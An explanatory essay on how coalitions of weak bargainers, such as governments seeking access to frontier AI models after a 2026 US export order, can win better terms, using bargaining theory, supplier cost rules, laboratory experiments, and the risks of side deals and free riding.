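# Coalitions of weak bargainers and what they can win from dominant technology suppliers

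## Who is bargaining, and what counts as a gain

When a few sellers control something that many others need, buyers with little influence alone sometimes negotiate as a group. Governments have tried this over oil, medicines and radio spectrum, and hospitals and libraries routinely do it over prices. AI customers got a new reason to try on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan or Italy, as The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) pointed out. The models were already off when the European Commission publicly objected that such controls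 "should not be discriminatory", which Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported on 14 June.

A weak bargainer is a party whose refusal to deal, on its own, does the supplier little harm. A French ministry, for example, would not have swayed Anthropic or Washington by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Weak bargainers need not be poor. Public authorities in the European Union buy roughly 2 trillion euros of goods, services and works a year, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), but any one of them is still a weak bargainer when it wants a frontier AI model.

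### The vocabulary, in one valley

Suppose thirty households in a valley each pay £40 a month to the only broadband company there. If one household cancels, the company loses £40 a month, which hardly affects it. The company is the dominant supplier, meaning one of a few sellers or technology holders (here the only one) that buyers cannot easily replace. A household that cancels still has a slow, patchy connection on its mobile phones. This is its fallback, what it gets if there is no deal, which economists also call its outside option or disagreement payoff.

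A lever is anything the group can do, or refuse to do, that makes the supplier offer better terms. The thirty households could all cancel on the same day, or they could sign a joint contract with a rival firm that is willing to put up a mast. The mass cancellation doesn't improve anyone's fallback and lasts only as long as people can put up with relying on their phones, while the mast improves their fallback permanently.

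The company can respond by offering half price to the farm with the only hill suitable for a mast if that farm leaves the coalition. This is a side deal, a separate agreement between the supplier and one member of the coalition. It costs the company £20 a month and may save it from cutting thirty bills.

### Who held the scarce technology

The historical cases involve different kinds of suppliers, and in the oil case the weak bargainers were not buyers. Oil-exporting states had the oil, but a handful of Western companies had the means to pump, ship, refine and sell it. Until the early 1970s, those companies also largely set the price that determined the states' income. Governments with patients to treat faced drug companies that held patents, often on pills that chemists in other countries knew how to make. Countries without satellites faced a few space powers, mainly the United States and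 the Soviet Union, that had the rockets and spacecraft. The orbits and frequencies belonged to nobody and in practice went to whoever claimed them first.

A drug company's hold over weaker bargainers was mostly legal, and a space power's came mostly from engineering and money. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) gets its hold from its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. As Lawfare explains, anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model independently. A drug patent discloses how to make the drug, but the leading labs keep their weights secret and sell access to models that run on machines they control. That is why Anthropic could turn off two of its models within hours.

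### The frontier AI market in December 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names seven American firms that build serious models (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) but describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies produce competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model without its maker's permission.

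Open-weight models are the main fallback for a buyer whom a frontier lab has cut off or priced out. How good a fallback they are depends on how far they lag behind proprietary models, and estimates of the lag vary with the measure used. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. By this count, on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American open-weight model Amazon Ergo was 177. *Open-weight models*, a running tracker by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap was not obviously closing. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. All of these estimates compare published scores, so they would miss a stronger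 model that a lab keeps to itself.

Being three or four months behind matters little for ordinary office work. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to its 58 on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. A lag matters more in cyber defence, where a defender six months behind may face attackers who are not. The June order also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

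The fallback has two more weaknesses. Users can keep a model they have downloaded, but nothing obliges Moonshot to release the next one. The model also needs chips to run on. Japan's Noetra project, which aims to build Japanese models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction even if its models are Japanese. Brookings still recommends keeping open-weight models in reserve, as one of several measures that would make it harder for a single supplier or government to halt everything.

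The home government, the state with legal power over a supplier, is a second party to the bargaining, and its interests are not the lab's. For most frontier labs, it is the United States. By Lawfare's account, the June order was the first time that any government enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. While the order was partly in force, Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that the administration was controlling which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the users of one of its models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the resulting arrangement de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) suggests that Beijing wants a similar say over its own companies.

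Anthropic complied with the order but said publicly that it disagreed, and it wanted its foreign customers back, so on that occasion it sided with buyers abroad against its own government. On price, the lab is the coalition's opponent, and Washington may not care. If a coalition negotiates a good contract with the lab alone, the lab's home government can still override it, probably with no more warning than Anthropic got.

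The home government may also object to the coalition itself. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, telling signatories of Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to have been a new Chinese-led organisation, but the draft doesn't name China, and its wording could equally cover a buyers' group of allies. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

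### Access terms and safety terms

A coalition can seek two kinds of terms from a lab. Access terms determine who may use a model, when, at what price, and with what protection against being cut off. Safety terms determine what a lab must test, disclose or report, and what it must not do.

A government can have a real role in a model's safety without gaining protection for its users. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the British government's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, but this work gave British users no protection in June.

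Access terms and safety terms can also conflict. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), and it concedes that this has hurt it with customers. A buyer with strict privacy rules would see a worse access term in the same policy that a safety negotiator would count as a gain. The June order took the models away from everyone, though the government apparently saw it as a safety measure. Anthropic's understanding was that a jailbreak had prompted it.

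Access terms and safety terms also differ in who benefits, which matters when designing a coalition. A lab can offer a discount or a guaranteed supply only to members, which gives outsiders a reason to join. If the lab agrees to test its models more thoroughly, people in every country are safer, including those whose governments did not join. Safety terms therefore encourage far more free riding, in which governments benefit from what a coalition wins without contributing to it.

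Open-weight models also affect access and safety negotiations differently. In an access negotiation they strengthen the buyers, who can credibly threaten to leave. In a safety negotiation they are part of the problem, because no lab can monitor or switch off a copy that runs on someone else's machine. A coalition that wins strict terms from three American labs does nothing to reduce that risk. For example, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

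### Telling a gain from a coincidence

Suppose the thirty households campaign for two years, their monthly bill falls from £40 to £30, and they report a saving of £10 a month in their newsletter. How much of that saving did they win by campaigning?

Estimating the campaign's gain means checking the earlier price trend, what people outside the coalition paid, and what else happened at the time. If the price had already been falling by £2 a year before anyone organised, it would have reached £36 anyway, and the campaign won at most £6. In the neighbouring valley, which had the same company and starting price but no campaign, the bill fell to £33 over the same two years, which reduces the possible gain to £3. If a satellite firm began selling in the first valley but not the second, the company may have cut its price to keep customers, and the campaign may have won nothing.

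| What the £30 is compared with | Price | Gain the campaign can claim |
|---|---|---|
| The old price | £40 | £10 |
| The earlier trend, continued | £36 | £6 |
| The neighbouring valley | £33 | £3 |
| The neighbouring valley, if the satellite firm explains the rest | £30 | £0 |

The comparison with outsiders is usually the most informative of these, but it can understate or overstate the gain. The company might have cut prices next door to stop the residents there from organising, in which case the campaign achieved more than £3 and non-members got part of it. Or it might have kept prices up next door to recover what it lost, which makes the campaign look more successful than it was. Checking when the neighbours' price moved, and looking at a third valley further off, helps to show which happened.

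When a coalition of sellers wins a higher price, the main alternative explanation is a tight market. Oil prices roughly quadrupled between late 1973 and early 1974, and OPEC usually gets the credit. But by then the United States had run out of spare oil production capacity, so some of the rise would probably have happened without OPEC.

AI of a given capability gets much cheaper over time, even without bargaining. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year. Suppose a group of governments announces that it has secured a frontier model at half price from the end of 2027. In October 2026, anyone with an account could already get something close to Claude Opus 5.5 at half its price, without a coalition. A discount like this is therefore weak evidence of a gain. Earlier access than outsiders get, or a notice period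 that holds when a government intervenes, would be better evidence, because time alone does not deliver them.

The end of the June episode shows how easy it is to credit a protest with a gain it may not have won. The Commission complained on 14 June, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. But access also came back for countries that had not complained, American customers had lost the models too, and Anthropic was pressing its own government the whole time. The Commission's objection may have helped, but the sequence of events does not show that it did.

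For safety terms, it makes more sense to compare labs that accepted the terms with labs that did not, because outsiders benefit as much as coalition members. It also helps to ask what each lab was already doing. If a coalition got Anthropic to agree to tests by the UK institute before each launch, it would have won very little beyond what already happened with Fable 5, unless the agreement made a voluntary practice binding.

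A last mistake is to learn only from the coalitions that succeeded. Far more has been written about OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, than about the council that copper exporters founded in 1967, which never achieved anything comparable. Brookings makes a similar comparison in European industrial policy, between Airbus and Gaia-X, a scheme for a European cloud. Airbus, often cited in speeches about cooperation, had a company with a balance sheet and customers placing binding orders, while Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for. Someone who studied only Airbus would learn that European governments can pool their efforts, but could easily miss which of its features mattered. A trait that the famous winners share, such as a charismatic founder or a dramatic walkout, is worth little as advice until one has checked how many failures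 had it too.

Anyone building a coalition first has to ask whether pooling would improve the members' terms, since thirty households without leverage would still be a weak bargainer together. The next step is to choose members and find ways to keep them from settling alone. The group then needs leverage, which it can get by withholding something the supplier needs, finding another source, buying together, outvoting the supplier's government, or securing a rule that reserves it a share. Drafting terms is worthwhile only once the group has leverage. With frontier labs, that means working out what access the leverage can win before trying to use it for safety.

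## Working out whether bargaining together will help

Buyers who bargain together can end up with worse terms than they would have got separately. Whether they do depends mostly on what each side would lose if the talks failed, and bargaining together changes that for both the supplier and the buyers. Economists have a simple way to calculate the result, which a negotiator can use to compare the members bargaining separately with the same members bargaining together.

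### Fallbacks and the split

The calculation goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash worked out how two people who could both gain from a deal would divide the gain. Nash listed a few conditions that a reasonable division should meet (for example, it wastes nothing, and two people in identical positions get the same) and proved, without modeling the haggling, that only one division meets them all. That division maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side would get without a deal.

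When the deal is about money, this means each side gets its own fallback plus half of what is left after subtracting both fallbacks from the deal's total value. Suppose broadband is worth £80 a month to a household in the valley and costs the company £10 to supply, so the deal creates £70. Without a deal, the household would rely on its phones, which are worth £10 a month to it, and the company would get nothing. That leaves £60 to split, so the household gets £10 plus £30 and pays £40 for broadband. If a rival's mast raised the household's fallback to £30, only £40 would be left to split, the household would get £50, and the price would fall to £30. Each extra pound of fallback lowers the price by 50p. Economists sometimes replace the equal split with 60:40 or 80:20 to allow for one side being more patient or more skilled.

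Nash's conditions don't explain how anyone would arrive at this division. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that two people who take turns making offers come very close to it, provided the formula uses the right fallback. If they are anxious to settle because the talks might collapse, the right fallback is what each would get after a collapse. If they merely dislike delay, it is what each gets while the talks continue.

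The distinction matters to any coalition with a mediocre alternative. Suppose the households can manage on their phones during the talks and can switch to the mast at any time. At £40 a month, the company's service leaves each household £40 of value, compared with £30 from the mast. The company knows nobody will leave, so the price stays at £40. A mast worth £45 would force the price down to £35, but one worth less than £40 would not change it. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) reports a laboratory test in which the prediction that an alternative is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually take it performed well against the conventional formula. So an open-weight model several months behind the frontier may be a weaker threat than it looks, because it lowers a lab's price only if the buyer would really move to it at the price on offer.

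### Twelve units, divided two ways

Suppose a seller has one licence, which it has no use for but either of two buyers could use to earn £12 million. If the buyers bid against each other, they push the price up to nearly £12 million. If they bid together and share the earnings, the seller has no other buyer. Neither side then gets anything without a deal, so they split the £12 million equally and the buyers get £6 million between them.

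Real buyers would probably gain less from bargaining together than theory predicts. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) let groups of three people bargain freely in a laboratory, and found that a strong position helped its holder only when they could credibly threaten to leave someone out. Even then, the split was much less unequal than theory predicts. Rival buyers who would get more than a tiny share by bargaining separately have less to gain by uniting.

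Now suppose that nobody earns anything unless all three agree, perhaps because each holds a patent that the product needs. Nash's rule gives them 4 each. If two of them bargain as one, there are only two sides, so each side gets 6 and the merged pair get 3 each, a quarter less than if they had bargained separately. The economist John Harsanyi pointed this out in 1977, and it is known as the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) gives an explanation taken from Chae and Heidhues, that the pair have swapped two rights to talk for one. Their fallback is zero whether or not they merge.

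Vidal-Puga's remedy lets members keep their rights by making a coalition's chance of making the next proposal proportional to its size. In the 12-unit case, the pair would then get 4 each again, so merging would neither hurt nor help them.

Merging helps its members only if they can do something without the third party. Vidal-Puga gives a three-person example in which two players can each make 1 unit alone. If they can make 2.5 together without the third, merging raises each one's expected share from about 1.22 to 1.25. If private information prevents them from making more than 2 together, merging lowers it from about 1.14 to 1.13. The differences are small, but they result only from changing what the pair can make on their own. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, reach the same conclusion more generally. They find that a coalition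 doesn't help its members when everyone must agree, but can help when some of the parties could make a deal without the others.

Unlike most purchases, many treaties need unanimity. Governments that can each veto a treaty's text may give something up by sending a single delegate.

### The supplier's costs

In most buyer coalitions, the members want separate units of the same thing, and the supplier could serve all, some or none of them. The effect of pooling then depends on how the supplier's costs change with volume.

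Suppose three buyers each value a unit at 10 and split any gain equally with the supplier, whose total cost is 1 for one unit, 4 for two and 9 for three. A buyer who negotiates alone expects the other two to sign, so its own deal raises the supplier's cost from 4 to 9. That deal creates a gain of 5, and the buyer gets 2.5. If the three negotiate together, either all of them sign or none does, so their deal creates a gain of 30 minus 9, or 21. The buyers get half of that, which is 3.5 each. They do better together because the price each pays then depends on the average cost of the three units, which is 3, rather than the cost of the last one, which is 5.

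Suppose instead that the supplier must still spend 9 to set up a production line, after which units cost nothing. In separate talks, each buyer pays 5 and gains 5. If one dropped out, the other two would still pay 10 between them, which covers the line, so the third unit costs the supplier nothing. If all three negotiate together, they can stop the line from being built, so its cost becomes part of what they are bargaining over. They again split 21 with the supplier and gain 3.5 each, which is 1.5 less than in separate talks.

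| Supplier's costs | Total for one, two and three units | Saved if one buyer drops out | Each buyer's gain, separate talks | Each buyer's gain, joint talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1, 4, 9 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Constant | 3, 6, 9 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed cost, not yet spent | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed cost, already spent | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The general rule follows in two lines. Let v be the value of a unit to a buyer, n the number of buyers, and C(n) the cost that the supplier could still avoid by not making n units. Then each buyer gains

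separately: ½ × [v − (C(n) − C(n−1))]

jointly: ½ × [v − C(n)/n]

Pooling helps when the last unit costs more to supply than the average unit, hurts when it costs less, and makes no difference when the two are equal.

Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, state the rule in terms of the supplier's surplus, which is what it earns not counting the buyers' payments. Merging helps buyers if each extra unit adds less to that surplus than the one before, and hurts them if it adds more. In an earlier version from labour economics, *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) found that two groups of workers at one firm unionise jointly if the firm can replace one group with the other, and separately if it needs both. The same logic applies to the 12-unit examples, where the rival bidders could replace each other and the patent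 holders could not.

A coalition of only some of the buyers can do unexpectedly badly. Suppose two of the three buyers join up before the supplier has built its line. The outsider still pays 5, which doesn't cover the line's cost of 9, so the pair decide whether the line gets built. They bargain over 16, which is their own 20 plus the outsider's 5 less the 9, and get half of it. Each of them gains 4, while the outsider gains 5. The economist Alexander Raskovich called a buyer in the pair's position pivotal. In *Asymmetric Bargaining Power and Pivotal Buyers*, Adilov and Alexander (2002) describe a pivotal buyer as "on the hook" for the supplier's costs.

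### Where the cost rule fails

Adilov and Alexander object that these models give every buyer the same share of the gain, regardless of the buyer's size. A merged group may win a larger share because it knows more about what others pay, keeps the better of its members' negotiators, worries less about risk or can wait longer. In their example, a buyer who values the product at 80 and keeps 80% of the gain pays 16, while a buyer who values it at 40 and keeps 30% pays 28. With enough skill, the three buyers who lose by pooling before the line is built could in principle avoid that loss, but they would have to take about 71% of the joint gain instead of half to match the 5 each that they get separately.

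Evidence from cable television suggests that buyers can gain by bargaining together, though the estimates conflict. Chipty and Snyder's estimates implied that merging should weaken cable operators in their talks with channels, so they concluded that operators merged to become more efficient. But Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, estimated that large distributors such as Comcast pay about 25% less for content than smaller ones. Both results depend on a model of the industry, and they could both be right if size brings advantages unrelated to the channels' costs. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, show that cable operators in two unconnected markets can gain bargaining power just by joining together.

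One such advantage is a better fallback. Suppose the rival's mast would cost £900 a month to run and give each household a connection worth £60. One household would pay far more for the mast than the connection is worth. Thirty households would pay £30 each and each come out £30 ahead, which is the improved fallback that cut the price to £30 earlier. Inderst makes the general point in *The Economics of Buyer Power*, an OECD talk, that a larger buyer can switch suppliers more cheaply per unit and that its threat to do so is more credible. Thirty hospitals could likewise share the computers and staff needed to run an open-weight model, though they would still have to be willing to carry out their threat to switch.

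Size can also make a buyer more dependent. A government that has moved forty agencies onto one supplier has forty systems to replace if the talks fail, and other suppliers may not have the capacity to take them all. *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations* implies that a larger buyer pays a higher unit price when sellers are strong enough bargainers, and a lower one otherwise. If so, the weak bargainers who most want to pool are also the most likely to lose by it. Inderst suggests that buyers in this position keep a second supplier in use.

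Buyers who compete with each other have another reason to be careful, because joining together can raise the price they pay. Schmal (2023), in *Downstream Profit Effects of Horizontal Mergers*, reworks another 1988 model by Horn and Wolinsky, in which two shops buy an identical product from one supplier. When the shops bargain separately, each strongly resists a higher wholesale price because it would lose customers to the other. A merger removes that risk, so the supplier can get a higher price. In the simplest version, the wholesale price rises from a sixth to a quarter of the most that any customer would pay, and the shops' combined profit falls by about 9%, even though they now have a monopoly. Schmal contrasts this with a model by von Ungern-Sternberg in which the merged shops gain. That model assumes that a shop with a lower wholesale price won't use it to take its rival's customers.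 This seems a strange assumption, though Schmal notes that it makes more sense if the shops bargain repeatedly. Health ministries face little of this risk because they don't compete for patients, but software companies that build similar products on the same AI model do compete for customers.

### What this implies for AI models

By the time anyone negotiates over access to a frontier model, the lab has already paid to train it. The costs it could still avoid are mostly those of running the model, which grow roughly in line with use. These are the already-spent and constant rows of the table, so pooling should have little effect on price. Under this bargaining model, a group of governments has no good reason to expect a discount simply because it is large.

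The answer changes if the coalition wants something the lab hasn't built, such as a model trained on its members' languages. The lab can still avoid the cost of building it, and a coalition that asks for it as a single customer will end up paying a good part of that cost. Even so, pooling may be the only practical way to get the model made, since each government might otherwise wait for another to go first.

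Pooling is more useful when computing capacity is scarce. Suppose a lab has room for exactly three more customers, three governments each value a place at 10, and other customers would pay 8, 6 and 4 if the governments left. If one government drops out, the lab sells its place for 8, so a deal with that government creates only 2, and the government gains 1 if the two sides split the surplus evenly. If all three bargain together and leave, the lab gets only 18 for the three places, so the joint deal creates 12 and each government gains 2. *Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (Inderst and Wey, 2007) analyses this case and finds that when suppliers have limited capacity or rising costs, large buyers reduce the value of the supplier's alternatives.

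Pooling works only if the lab's other customers offer less and less as it goes down the queue. With a long queue of customers who would all pay 8, each government gains 1 whether it pools or not. So a shortage of chips doesn't by itself give a coalition leverage. The coalition also has to be big enough that the lab would struggle to replace it, and one that uses 1% of the lab's capacity is probably too small.

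### Tests in the laboratory

Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, tested the cost rule. They had 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, trade for real money over 60 rounds. Each market had one seller and three buyers, two who wanted one unit each and one who wanted two. Each unit was worth 100 points to any buyer. Making all four units always cost the seller 80 points, but the cost of each successive unit rose in some markets, stayed the same in others, and fell in the rest. The buyers bid at the same time, and the seller accepted or rejected each bid.

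Because the seller could only say yes or no, theory predicts that each buyer will offer just enough to cover the extra cost of serving it. With rising costs, that is 60 for a small buyer, who has to pay for the most expensive unit, and 37.5 a unit for the large buyer, who pays the average of the last two. These were the average bids per unit over the last 30 rounds:

| Cost of each successive unit | Large buyer's bid | Small buyer's bid | Theory: large, small |
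|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 15, 60 | 39.5 | 44.8 | 37.5, 60 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 34.6 | 34.5 | 20, 20 |
| 60, 15, 5, 0 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 20 on average, in many possible splits |

The large buyer got a discount in markets where costs were rising, but size made no difference where costs were constant or falling. In the markets with rising costs, the large buyer bid 12% less than the small buyers, or 14% less counting only accepted bids. Sellers there rejected 10% of the large buyer's bids and 40% of the small buyers'.

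The rule predicted the direction correctly, but the discount was about 5 points where theory predicted 22.5, mostly because small buyers refused to bid anywhere near 60. Normann and colleagues found that a taste for fairness explained little of the gap. Miscalculation and learning are likelier causes. They also found no sign of the penalty described in the cost rule, although theory allowed for several outcomes when costs fall. And the large buyer was one person who wanted two units, whereas the members of a real coalition also have to agree with one another.

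A coalition can lose some of what it gains by bargaining together. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could bargain with a third separately or as a joint venture. They formed the joint venture far more often than theory predicted. This lowered the third player's payoff but didn't significantly raise their own.

Other experiments have found that buyers can gain from concentration for reasons unrelated to the seller's costs. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle (2006), in *Buyer Concentration as a Source of Countervailing Power*, had a monopolist set prices for either two buyers or four. Prices were significantly lower with two buyers, which they attribute to the monopolist's caution, since losing one customer out of two is much worse than losing one out of four. Ruffle's survey, *Buyer countervailing power*, found laboratory support for every tested explanation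 of large buyers' discounts. That is encouraging, but because the experiments haven't ruled out any of the explanations, a negotiator still has to work out which of them applies.

Normann and colleagues also mention two field studies in which large buyers got discounts from competing suppliers but not from monopolists. One explanation, due to Snyder, is that suppliers find it hard to keep prices high together when a single order is big enough to be worth undercutting the others for. *When Do Large Buyers Pay Less?*, an experiment that varied the number of sellers and the relative size of the buyers, found results close to the theory's predictions. For a coalition negotiating with frontier labs, competition between the labs may matter more than their costs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have reason to want an order that would otherwise go to one of the other two, but this doesn't help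 a coalition that needs one particular model.

### Galbraith and Stigler

John Kenneth Galbraith popularised the idea that buyers should organise against powerful sellers. He argued in 1952 that power on one side of a market tends to produce opposing power on the other, as when unions face large employers or chain stores face large manufacturers. He called this countervailing power, and thought it did much of what economists had expected competition to do. Countervailing power is now a standard argument in competition cases, according to Oxera's *Empirical analysis of buyer power*.

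George Stigler replied in 1954 that Galbraith had given no reason why a big buyer and a big seller would get rid of monopoly profits when they could share them. A supermarket chain that negotiates a lower price from a manufacturer can keep the difference. The American Antitrust Institute (2020), a research and advocacy group, has a similar worry about letting firms merge or collaborate to stand up to a powerful supplier. It calls the argument for allowing this superficially appealing and says its supporters have not based it on factual analysis.

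Stigler's objection applies most strongly to middlemen. If a health ministry pays less for an AI model that its own hospitals use, the public keeps the saving, and the whole purpose was to move money from the lab to the ministry. But buyers outside the coalition may end up paying more. Inderst describes a "waterbed effect", in which a discount for a strong buyer comes with worse terms for weak ones, and says it is more likely when the weak buyers are already struggling. If the other buyers are strong, they may get a discount too. A coalition of middle-income countries should therefore consider how its discount would affect poorer countries that haven't joined, especially if it hopes to recruit them later.

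### A checklist for the negotiator

Competition law comes before any of these questions. Firms that bargain jointly may need permission, and public bodies may have to follow procurement rules.

1. Can the supplier go ahead without some of the members? If it needs every one of them, separate seats are worth more than a single delegation, unless the group can keep its members' rights to make proposals.
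2. How much would the supplier lose if the whole group left, compared with the sum of what it would lose if each member left alone? If the group's departure would hurt more than that sum, pooling is worth trying. Waiting lists, usage caps and slow delivery are signs of a capacity limit, but the negotiator also needs to know how much the customers next in line would pay.
3. Which of the supplier's costs are still avoidable? Before asking for something new, the group should find out whether other customers would pay for it anyway. If they would, it is cheaper for the members to sign up separately.
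4. Do the members compete with one another? If they do, a joint price may be higher than the prices they would have got separately.
5. Is there an alternative that the group could afford and no member could? If so, would the members really use it at the price now on offer? A trial run by two or three of them would answer that, and would also show the supplier that the threat is real.
6. How many suppliers could take the whole order? With two or more, the group should ask for competing bids before it discusses terms with any of them.
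7. Does the supplier already give volume discounts to anyone who buys enough? Then the members can get one by ordering together, and needn't bargain at all.
8. What is the likely gain after the costs of running the group? The 12% discount in the laboratory came from a seller whose last unit cost three-quarters of its total bill. Where costs are flat, the safer assumption is zero, and the group should have some other reason to exist, such as a shared fallback or a term that the supplier won't discuss with small customers.

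## Choosing members and keeping them from settling alone

A coalition can fall apart before it wins anything, even if its members would gain from bargaining together. The supplier may win over a few members with side deals, or some governments may free ride on the others' work. Side deals are the main danger when a coalition seeks access terms, and free riding when it seeks safety terms.

### What it costs to buy members off

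Suppose ten governments negotiate as a group with one supplier, and they will win terms worth £3 million to each of them if at least seven refuse to settle alone. To defeat the group, the supplier needs four members to settle separately. Each of the four will want slightly more than the £3 million it gives up, so the side deals will cost the supplier just over £12 million. The supplier will pay for them if the group's terms would cost it £30 million, but it will accept the group's terms if they would cost it £10 million.

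The members stand to gain £30 million in both cases, and only the cost to the supplier differs. A coalition is therefore safer when it asks for things that are worth more to its members than they cost the supplier. A discount doesn't meet this condition, because the supplier loses every pound the members save. A year's notice before any cut-off might be worth a lot to a hospital and cost little to a supplier that doesn't plan to cut anyone off.

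How much more the terms must be worth depends on how many members can leave before the coalition fails:

| Members who must hold firm | Side deals that defeat the group | Their cost, just over | What the terms must be worth to members, as a multiple of their cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | £3m | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | £12m | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7 | £21m | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10 | £30m | 1 |

A coalition that needs all ten of its members is the easiest to break, so it helps to recruit a few more than the plan requires or to choose a threat that four members could carry out.

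These sums also assume that the members trust one another. A member who sees a 50% chance that the coalition will collapse expects only £1.5 million from staying, so the supplier can settle with four such members for just over £6 million. Terms that would cost the supplier £10 million, which were safe when everyone was confident, stop being safe once each member puts the chance of collapse above one in six.

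*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives an example in which a monopolist asks its 100 customers to promise not to buy from a possible rival. The rival needs 15 customers to cover its costs, so 86 signatures will keep it out. A customer who expects the others to sign expects the rival to stay out, so it loses nothing by signing. All 100 may sign for almost no payment, although they would all be better off if none did.

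Approaching customers one at a time can work even when buying enough signatures would cost the monopolist too much. Suppose it needs 90 of 100 customers to sign to keep a rival out, each customer would gain 14 from the rival's arrival, and the monopolist would earn 10 from each customer by preventing it. Buying 90 signatures at full price would cost 1,260, for a gain of only 1,000. Now suppose the monopolist has already paid 70 customers in full, for 980. The last 20 signatures it needs would cost 280, and keeping the rival out would earn it 300 from the 30 customers who haven't signed, so it would go ahead. The next ten customers can see that refusing won't bring in the rival, so they sign for nothing, as do the rest. Working backwards, the earliest customers have no better reason to refuse, and with these numbers the monopolist could get every signature almost free.

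Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected parts of this analysis. In a reply with the same title, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the correction and stressed that this kind of exclusion normally costs too much and pays only under limited conditions. One condition is that the rival needs a certain scale. If one customer could bring in the rival alone, that customer would know its refusal mattered and would demand the full 14. Similarly, a coalition is harder to break if it includes a member big enough to keep the alternative going alone.

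Regular meetings will probably do little for a coalition whose members remain free to accept different terms. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the monopolist's problem in a laboratory experiment. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting buyers communicate made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the seller could treat buyers differently, communication led it to make divide-and-conquer offers instead, and exclusion became more likely.

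### Why large groups free ride

When outsiders get the benefit too, the supplier needn't buy anyone off. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many countries would join an agreement of this kind. Suppose joining costs a country 5, and each member's effort gives every country 2, whether it has joined or not. With *k* members, each member gets 2*k* − 5 and each outsider gets 2*k*:

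| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 |

Two members would lose by making the effort, so they wouldn't make it. Three members gain 1 each, and none of them will leave, because the other two would then stop and the leaver would get nothing. A fourth country has no reason to join, since joining would cut its gain from 6 to 3. The group therefore settles at three members, whether the world has ten countries or two hundred. In general, the group size is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of joining to the benefit of one member's effort, here 5/2.

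Economists call a coalition self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues applied the same test to price cartels in 1983.

If four members threatened to stop work when anyone left, the threat would not be credible, because each of the three who remained would lose a gain of 1 by carrying it out. Barrett counts a punishment as credible only if the countries imposing it would not do better, separately or together, by letting the offence go. The same test applies to punishing members who stay in and cheat, as oil exporters do when they pump more than their quotas. A punishment that stops countries from leaving is usually enough to stop them from cheating.

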